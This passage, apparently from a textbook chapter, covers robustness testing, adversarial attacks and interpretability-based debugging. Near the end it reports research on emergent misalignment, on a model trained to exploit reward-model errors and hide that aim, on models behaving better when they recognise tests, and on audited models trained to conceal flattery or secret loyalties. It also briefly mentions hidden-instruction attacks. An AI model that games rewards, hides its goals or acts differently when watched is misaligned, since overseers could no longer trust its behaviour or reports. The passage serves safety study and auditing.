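The flip rate is the share of cases whose output changes under a perturbation T,

flip rate = (number of cases with f(T(x)) ≠ f(x)) / n.

Suppose the clinic adds typing errors to 1,000 messages and runs model B from the earlier comparison on both versions. The errors flip 35 outputs, 20 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls from 96.0% to 95.5%, which looks harmless because most of the flips cancel out in the average. The flip rate is 3.5%, seven times the fall in accuracy.

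The fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of 0.7. The interval for the flip rate is 2.5% to 4.8%, so the test shows that typing errors affect the model's output.

The direction of the flips also matters. For example, 12 of the 20 harmful flips might be urgent messages that the model no longer flags, and 3 of the 15 helpful flips might be urgent messages that it now flags.

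| 1,000 messages, 50 urgent | Original | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | 5 | 14 |
| Needless callbacks | 35 | 31 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Total cost | 130 units | 297 units |

The cost more than doubles while accuracy falls by half a point. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of flips in each direction, with separate counts for important subsets of the data, since patients writing in a second language may make different errors. Reviewers can also use these counts to compare two versions of a model when deciding on release.

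Language models can give different outputs to the same input, which complicates these tests. Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. Only 28% failed every time, and 62% failed in more than half of the runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but the other 38% failed in at most half of the runs. A team can measure this randomness by running the unchanged messages twice. If 2% of outputs change without any edit, a flip rate of 3.5% after typing errors is much weaker evidence of a fault.

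### Checking that the meaning has survived

A changed output is a fault only if the correct output stayed the same. When Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand, they judged 62% to be real faults. Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One edit changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which a person might not understand either. In other cases, the software failed to recognise that two differently worded answers agreed.

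To check automatically that a reworded input keeps its meaning, many testers convert both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and keep only pairs whose embeddings are close. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) uses this method to select synonyms for medical terms. One of its examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument. The words have similar embeddings because they are closely related, but they are not interchangeable. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" may also have similar embeddings.

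A stricter approach is to have several judges review each edit. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests how language models choose between protecting living things and objects. The researchers discarded a reworded prompt if either of two judges rejected it on any criterion, which left 262 prompts. They selected the prompts without using the tested models' answers, so they could not favour edits that produced a particular result.

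Changing a number in the input can change the correct answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapped neighbouring characters in mathematics problems that language models had solved. The models' answers became wrong in 77% of cases when a swap involved a number and in 33% when it did not. But a swap that turns 16 into 61 creates a different problem, and the test counts a correct answer to the new problem as an error. The 33% is therefore the fairer measure of how typing errors affect the models.

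With only 35 flips, the clinic doesn't need an automatic check. A nurse can read both versions of each message, without seeing the model's outputs, and decide whether they call for the same response.

### Corrupted images

Image classifiers have the longest record of average-case tests, which measure performance over many typical changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and pixelation, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. For corruption c, the error score compares a model's error rates E with those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012,

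CE_c = 100 × Σ_s E_s,c(model) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet),

where each sum runs over the five severities. The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

A model can have a lower score even if corruption does just as much damage. Suppose AlexNet is wrong on 44% of clean images and 80% of blurred ones, and a newer model is wrong on 24% and 60%. The newer model's score for blur is 75, which looks like a clear improvement, but blur raises each model's error rate by 36 percentage points. The benchmark's relative score, which subtracts the clean error first, is 100, meaning that the newer model is more accurate but no more robust to blur.

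In 2019 a standard ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7. *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, an archived leaderboard, lists 28.2 for DINOv2, a model from 2023. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, has a similar test with the small images of CIFAR-10. Its top entry is 92.78% accurate on corrupted images and 96.56% on clean ones, which leaves little room to distinguish the best models.

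### Typing errors in language models

Language models are still sensitive to spelling errors. Zhu and colleagues put an error into one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of questions on reading, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Clean text | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
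| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Adding filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models. The researchers attribute the difference between filler words and misspellings to how models split text into tokens. A misspelled word breaks into unusual fragments, while "um" adds a familiar token and leaves the other words intact. Errors typical of speech recognition and scanning also did little harm to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though that test used only 100 questions per dataset.

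The size of these effects is uncertain. The results for the GPT models come from 100 questions per set, so the apparent harm from reasoning needs confirmation. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, swapped letters reduced accuracy by 28 points in the main experiment but by only 1 point in a control experiment with the same error rate.

Correcting the text before the model answers can help, but it can also lower accuracy further. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to mistyped keys on reading questions, but reduced accuracy further when letters were in the wrong order. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to correct the text cut its own accuracy on the reading questions from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote passages that contained the answers. A clinic that adds a correction step should therefore test the whole system again, including on messages with no errors.

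### Prompt wording, format and option order

The clinic can keep its prompt the same, even though every patient words their message differently. Prompt sensitivity still matters because a result obtained with one prompt may not hold after someone edits it, or with another equally reasonable prompt.

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews research in which outputs varied with prompt format, the wording of the answer options, and the choice and order of examples. The effects can be large in small models. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.913 with one prompt for a task and 0.551 with a neutral rewording.

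Testing only one wording can also produce a false research finding. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines whether emotional or simple objections are more likely to make a model abandon its answer. The same team had earlier found a large difference (odds ratio 4.0) for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The difference was no longer significant when the team used five wordings of each kind of objection instead of one.

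Stronger models seem less sensitive to small input changes. Alkaeed cites research in which larger models were less sensitive to the prompt, and a study in which changing the order of the answer options reduced GPT-4's accuracy by only about 3%. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models with four versions of each prompt. Among the models fine-tuned for the task, the smallest Qwen models varied most. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable change in the behaviour of four recent models when their prompts were reworded, though it says that its test does not cover every possible rewording.

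Difficult tasks can make a strong model sensitive again. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), requiring a structured output format can be harmless for strong models and severely harmful for weak ones. But even Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 percentage points on AIME competition mathematics problems, which were close to the limit of its ability. So a strong model that is stable on easy questions may not be stable on the hardest messages in the inbox.

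*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites the recommendation to report how results vary across plausible formats instead of giving one result. The clinic could write five reasonable prompts before testing and report the range of sensitivity and cost. If it then uses the best one, it needs new messages to measure that prompt's performance, for the same reason it does after choosing among versions of a model.

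### Equal on the test set, different under stress

Two classifiers can perform equally well on held-out data and still respond differently to perturbations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equivalent held-out performance. The random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as a network's starting weights, may affect which of these models the developers get.

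The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. They tested them on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
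| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the results are normally distributed, about 95% of copies would score between 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary images, but between 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, and accuracy on one type of corruption did not reliably predict accuracy on another.

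D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUROC varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test set. Two versions had nearly identical calibration curves for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but a statistical test indicated that sample size alone did not explain the extra variation.

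Underspecification also affected which stereotypes language models learned. Among 100 versions of BERT trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scores on the main test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between each version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, so the clinic has to repeat the test after retraining, even if the data and code are the same. Because trained copies vary, the developers can also train several and keep the one whose output changes least under perturbation, provided they confirm the choice on perturbed messages they did not use to make it.

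### Worst-case changes

A worst-case test searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget. For images, a common budget is 8/255, which allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right under every allowed change,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x_i + δ) = y_i),

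where δ is the change, ε is the budget, y_i is the right label and 1(…) is the same indicator as in the definition of multicalibration.

Testers cannot try every allowed change on models of realistic size, so they use attacks, which are programs that search for a harmful change. An attack can miss harmful changes that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes it too high. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack finds harmful changes for 200 of those 900. Measured robust accuracy is 70%. If a second attack succeeds on another 100 of them, it falls to 60%, although the model is the same.

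AutoAttack, the usual test, combines four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them and cites advice from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues to adapt attacks to the defence, use several kinds and check that each has run long enough. Poor software can inflate results. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public code libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the originals, and that comparisons often allow attacks unequal amounts of computation.

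AutoAttack can be too weak. RobustBench lists a defence with a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a stronger attack. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. The table shows some results from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, with a budget of 8/255 and the strongest attack known for each model.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
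|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, an early defence from 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, present leader | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, present leader | 75.2% | 42.7% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a defence from 2024 first on CIFAR-10. Despite years of work on these small images, that defence fails on about a quarter of them when an attacker makes changes that a person would barely notice.

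Most leading defences use adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. A bank that expects deliberate fraud might accept that loss, but a clinic with few adversaries would probably gain little from adversarial training.

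### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common class. The noise in each input value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p, which must be above one half, be the probability that the model gives the top class for a noisy copy. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common class stays the same for every change whose length is less than

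R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because a small move of the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, a change of length r reduces the top-class probability to

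Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The top class therefore still wins.

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values. If these are on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 3/255. RobustBench's budget of 8/255 per value allows changes of length up to 1.74, so this certificate covers only some of the changes within that budget.

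The software also has to estimate p. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the top class, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.88, which reduces the radius to 0.59. Each decision then takes 1,000 runs of the model. More noise increases the radius for a given p but also makes the image harder to recognise, which tends to lower p. The method guarantees only that the output is stable, so the model may still be consistently wrong.

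The method does not transfer directly to the clinic's messages because text has no equivalent of adding 0.01 to a pixel's brightness. Even deleting a short word such as "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Attacks on language models

Text has no agreed perturbation budget. An attacker can write anything, including instructions hidden in a document the model will read or a long conversation that gradually leads the model away from its rules. Alkaeed reports that adversarial prompts can cause medical language models to recommend incorrect doses or omit critical findings.

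Testers usually report the share of attacks that succeed. As with images, a low share may only mean that the attacks were weak. An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A clinic should therefore also limit the harm a successful attack can do, for example by ensuring that the model that sorts messages cannot change prescriptions.

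### Whether artificial changes predict real failures

Researchers disagree about how much artificial perturbations reveal about performance in use. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their typing errors are synthetic. The choice of perturbation also matters, since swapped letters did far more harm in their tests than speech-recognition errors. D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one corruption does not predict performance on another, which is a further reason not to treat a benchmark score as a general measure of robustness.

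Artificial tests are useful because they isolate a cause. If real messages with typing errors have more wrong labels, the errors may be responsible, or the patients who make them may be more seriously ill. Changing only the spelling separates the two explanations. Artificial tests can also reveal faults that customer feedback has missed, as the Microsoft team found with CheckList, though Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure how often those faults affected customers.

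Artificial tests are therefore better at showing that a fault exists than at estimating how often it will occur. The clinic can estimate the frequency by reversing the test. Suppose staff correct only the spelling in 500 real messages that contain typing errors, and 5 outputs flip. The flip rate is 1%, with an interval of 0.4% to 2.3%, compared with 3.5% for the artificial errors. If a fifth of all messages contain typing errors, about 20 in every 10,000 would get a different output because of them, compared with 70 if we used the rate from the artificial test.

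This check covers only the errors that patients already make. If the clinic plans to introduce a new message form or accept dictated messages, it has no real examples of the errors these will bring, so artificial changes are the best evidence it can get before release.

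## Using interpretability to find faults in a model

Perturbation tests show whether a change to the input alters the output, but someone has to think of the change first. Interpretability methods can suggest which changes to try. They work best within a debugging loop, in which developers collect failures, form a hypothesis about what the model relies on, test it by changing the input or the model, repair the fault and retest on new data.

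### One turn of the loop

Suppose a nurse reads the 50 urgent messages that model B missed. Only 5 of them contain "Forwarded by reception", the standard line that receptionists used to add to worrying messages. The line appears in 300 of the 500 urgent test messages, so the model missed 5 of the 300 messages with it (2%) and 45 of the 200 without it (23%).

Model B may therefore rely on the line. But receptionists may also have forwarded the most obvious emergencies, which the model would have caught without it. To find out, the developers delete only the line from the 300 messages and run the model again. Suppose the number of misses rises from 5 to 60. As a control, they leave the line in and delete a different standard sentence instead, and the model still misses 5. The line then accounts for 55 correct decisions.

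Average accuracy did not reveal this fault because the held-out messages also contained the line. If the receptionists stopped adding it, accuracy would fall only from 96% to about 95.5%, but the total cost would rise from 1,300 to 2,345 units, assuming the number of needless callbacks stayed the same.

The obvious fix is to remove the line from the training messages and retrain. The new model could still pick up another trace of forwarding, such as a change in formatting. The developers therefore repeat the deletion test, read the new failures and measure the improvement on fresh messages.

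### Tools that suggest a hypothesis

Some models are readable by design. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results,

log-odds(Y = 1) = β + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j),

where the last sum covers a few chosen pairs of features. Anyone can plot each f and see exactly what the feature contributes. This works well for a table of ages and test results, but less well for free text or images, where a single word or pixel means little by itself.

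For other models, developers can use attribution, which divides an output among the input features. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, gives each feature the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the features could become known. With n features in a set N, and v(S) for the score when only the features in S are known,

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

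where the sum covers every subset S of N that leaves out feature i. Suppose a message contains both "chest pain" and the reception line.

| Known features | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "Chest pain" only | 0.25 |
| Reception line only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.85 |

"Chest pain" adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The line adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its value is 0.50. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.85. A nurse would expect the symptom to matter more than the line, so the line is worth testing. An exact calculation for 20 features needs over a million subsets, so SHAP, the usual software, approximates it.

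A sensible-looking Shapley value can still be wrong about the model. The software has to fill in the features it treats as unknown, and it can do this in more than one way. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.85 to every message that contains the line and 0.05 to every other message, ignoring symptoms. If 10% of messages contain the line, and the same 10% mention chest pain, the average score is 0.13. If the software fills in whatever usually accompanies the known features, the line and chest pain each imply the other. In a message with both, each gets a value of 0.36, although the model ignores chest pain. If the software instead draws the unknown feature at random from all messages, chest pain gets 0 and the line gets 0.72. This describes the model correctly, but it requires running the model on combinations that never occur in real messages, where its output may be erratic.

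Gradient methods measure how much the score would change if each input value changed slightly. For images, developers usually display the result as a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels. A plain gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. If the score is x up to a maximum of 1, then at x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x produced the entire score. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline input x̄ to x,

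IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα, for α from 0 to 1.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

Training-data attribution methods search the training set for the source of an output. Influence functions, a common version, estimate how the loss on a test case would change if a given training case had less weight. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment by Koh and Liang, who flipped 10% of the training labels and showed that influence functions could help find the flipped labels. At the clinic, the method might trace a missed emergency to a similar old message that a nurse had labelled wrongly.

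Language models also allow work on their internal activations. A probe, as in the section on confidence, can detect whether the activations contain some piece of information. It can't show that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few directions from a very large set,

h ≈ b + Σ a_k d_k, with most of the a_k equal to zero.

Researchers call each direction d_k a feature, and work out what it represents by reading the texts on which a_k is highest. They then test this interpretation with activation steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to h, giving h + λd_k, while the model runs. If the output changes as predicted, the direction affects the model's behaviour.

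### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project chose logistic regression anyway.

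Another model in the project learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

A test on held-out patients could not reveal the danger, because the asthma patients among them had received the same care and the low predicted risk was correct for them. The prediction would become wrong once a hospital used it to send asthma patients home, since they would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

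The evidence for the fault was the readable rule and knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients. Nobody could ethically test it by withholding intensive care. The researchers inferred, without finding the asthma pattern inside the neural networks, that the networks must have learned it too. They rejected the networks mainly because nobody could tell what similar patterns they might contain. Pregnancy, for example, might also lead to more aggressive treatment and so to a misleadingly low predicted risk.

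Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project's data and tested it on 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so the readable model was no less accurate here. The asthma pattern appeared again, as one of 56 terms that an expert could inspect and edit. If such a term subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds of a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the model predicts 6.3%, and setting the term to zero restores the 10%.

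Reading the other terms exposed further problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the data contained no patients in that range, apparently because every normal heart rate had been recorded as zero.

Repairing the model is easier than proving that the repair is right. AUROC might fall after the repair, because outcomes in the old test set reflect the intensive care that asthma patients received and so favour the original model. Without that care, asthma patients have a higher risk than others, but the data don't show how much higher, so zero is only a cautious guess. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the original model was good for health insurers, who need to predict outcomes under existing care, but needed repair before anyone used it to choose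 treatment.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has no lasting connection with it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

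For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. In the second, the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain but still from separate collections.

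| Training data | AUROC on held-out images from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Each model lost about half or more of its advantage over guessing. To check for other causes, DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models and, separately, counted images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The loss remained in both cases.

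The researchers then used saliency maps to find out what the models relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, image edges and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. As a second source of hypotheses, the researchers trained a generative network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The network changed the appearance of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also added or removed markers.

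DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, though the probability stayed near 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more.

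In another test, moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by about 6.5, but the predicted probability was still below 1%. These edits used very few images, so they are better evidence that the shortcuts existed than of how often the shortcuts decided the result.

Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut, because differences in patients' positioning appeared in both datasets and a model could use them to do well on either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. They recommend collecting training images the way the hospital will collect them when the model is in use, but they did not test a repaired model.

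Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of these models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors normally relied on laboratory tests. Other shortcuts are harder to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which vary with the equipment, can also act as shortcuts in such images. A saliency map has no obvious way to highlight a difference that covers the whole image.

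### Does the explanation depend on the model?

A saliency map that highlights a plausible object may reflect the image more than the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels. The network memorises more than 95% of those labels but does no better than guessing on new images. If a map depends on what the original network learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

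Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the weights did. These two methods act rather like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

After randomisation, the integrated gradients maps still showed a bird, but the signs had changed, so pixels that had counted for the prediction might now count against it. When the comparison included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, which preserves the object's shape even when the gradients are meaningless. The COVID-19 study used Expected Gradients, an extension of this method, so its edited X-rays are stronger evidence than its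 maps.

Later work has partly answered the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested without modified gradients, including a version of SHAP, responded to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes how the gradient × input method assigns credit, so that the outline of a digit disappears from the map when the network was trained only on shuffled labels. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still not help anyone find a fault.

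### Can people find faults with explanations?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers. For one, they trained a model on photographs in which every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest behind it. The model could then classify backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy. The attribution methods they tried mostly highlighted the background.

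The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a model trained with the correct label. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could hardly tell from the map that the label was wrong. In the third test, with random weights, the methods that modify how gradients pass through the network again failed to respond. In the fourth, maps for unfamiliar kinds of images often looked like those from a model trained on such images.

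The same study asked 54 people to act as quality testers for models that identify dog breeds. They saw each model's predictions with maps from one of three methods and rated their willingness to recommend it from 1 to 5. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings for the three methods were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or random weights, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The task may partly explain this, since people who can recognise a dog's breed don't need a map to notice a mistake.

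The 2020 experiments used faults that the researchers already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To the training images from one class, they added a signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and compared the faulty models with normal ones, for which the figure was less than 10%.

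When the test images contained the tag, gradient-based maps usually highlighted it, but they also highlighted it for normal models that did not rely on it. On the hand X-rays, similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal models' maps, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty models' maps. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur. If a developer inspected only images without the signal, the maps had nothing suspicious to highlight.

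A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, gave similar results. It compared influence functions with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-supplied concept such as stripes. The table shows median willingness to recommend a model, where 5 means "definitely".

| Explanation | Normal model | Faulty model, signal unknown | Faulty model, warned of possible signals |
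|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first column gives ratings from people who had received no warning. Explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is some help but not a rejection. Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible signals rejected the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation when the signal is unknown, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some may be effective. Explanations also help with certain simpler faults. In a user study from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), people looked for a bug in how a model handled missing values. Those with SHAP or an additive model did consistently better than those who saw only predictions or used LIME,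 which fits a simple model around each case.

This evidence supports using attributions to generate hypotheses and then testing each one by intervention. If a map highlights the reception line, the clinic can delete that line and see within minutes whether the prediction changes. The clinic learns little about whether the model is sound from maps that all look sensible, so it should still read the cases the model gets wrong and check its performance on subgroups of the data.

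### Persona features in language models

The most complete example of debugging a language model by examining its internals concerns emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, to give malicious replies to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

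The researchers ran 44 test questions through the model before and after this training and compared its activations, using a sparse autoencoder to divide them into 2.1 million features. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The top feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained versions.

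This suggests why narrow training had such broad effects. When the model adopts the character of someone who gives bad advice, the bad answers in the training data become more likely, but that character also behaves badly elsewhere. The repair was simple for a model trained on insecure code: 35 training steps on correct code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, on a wider range of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level.

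Internal evidence also gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests found more deception.

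Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this audit was relatively easy. They already knew the misbehaviour, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a brief period of training. A team that looked only at the training data could still have found the feature among the 100 whose activity rose most, but would not have known which of them mattered.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models, so the finding is not limited to GPT-4o. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the texts most closely associated with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

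Developers have begun to use evidence from a model's internals when deciding whether to release it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising artificial tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

### Audits and simpler methods

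An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a fault that someone else has planted. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers, and to conceal this objective. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and failed. The results show that access helps, but they don't show how much looking inside the model contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

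In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models through ordinary chat and at most one extra tool. They counted an investigation as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

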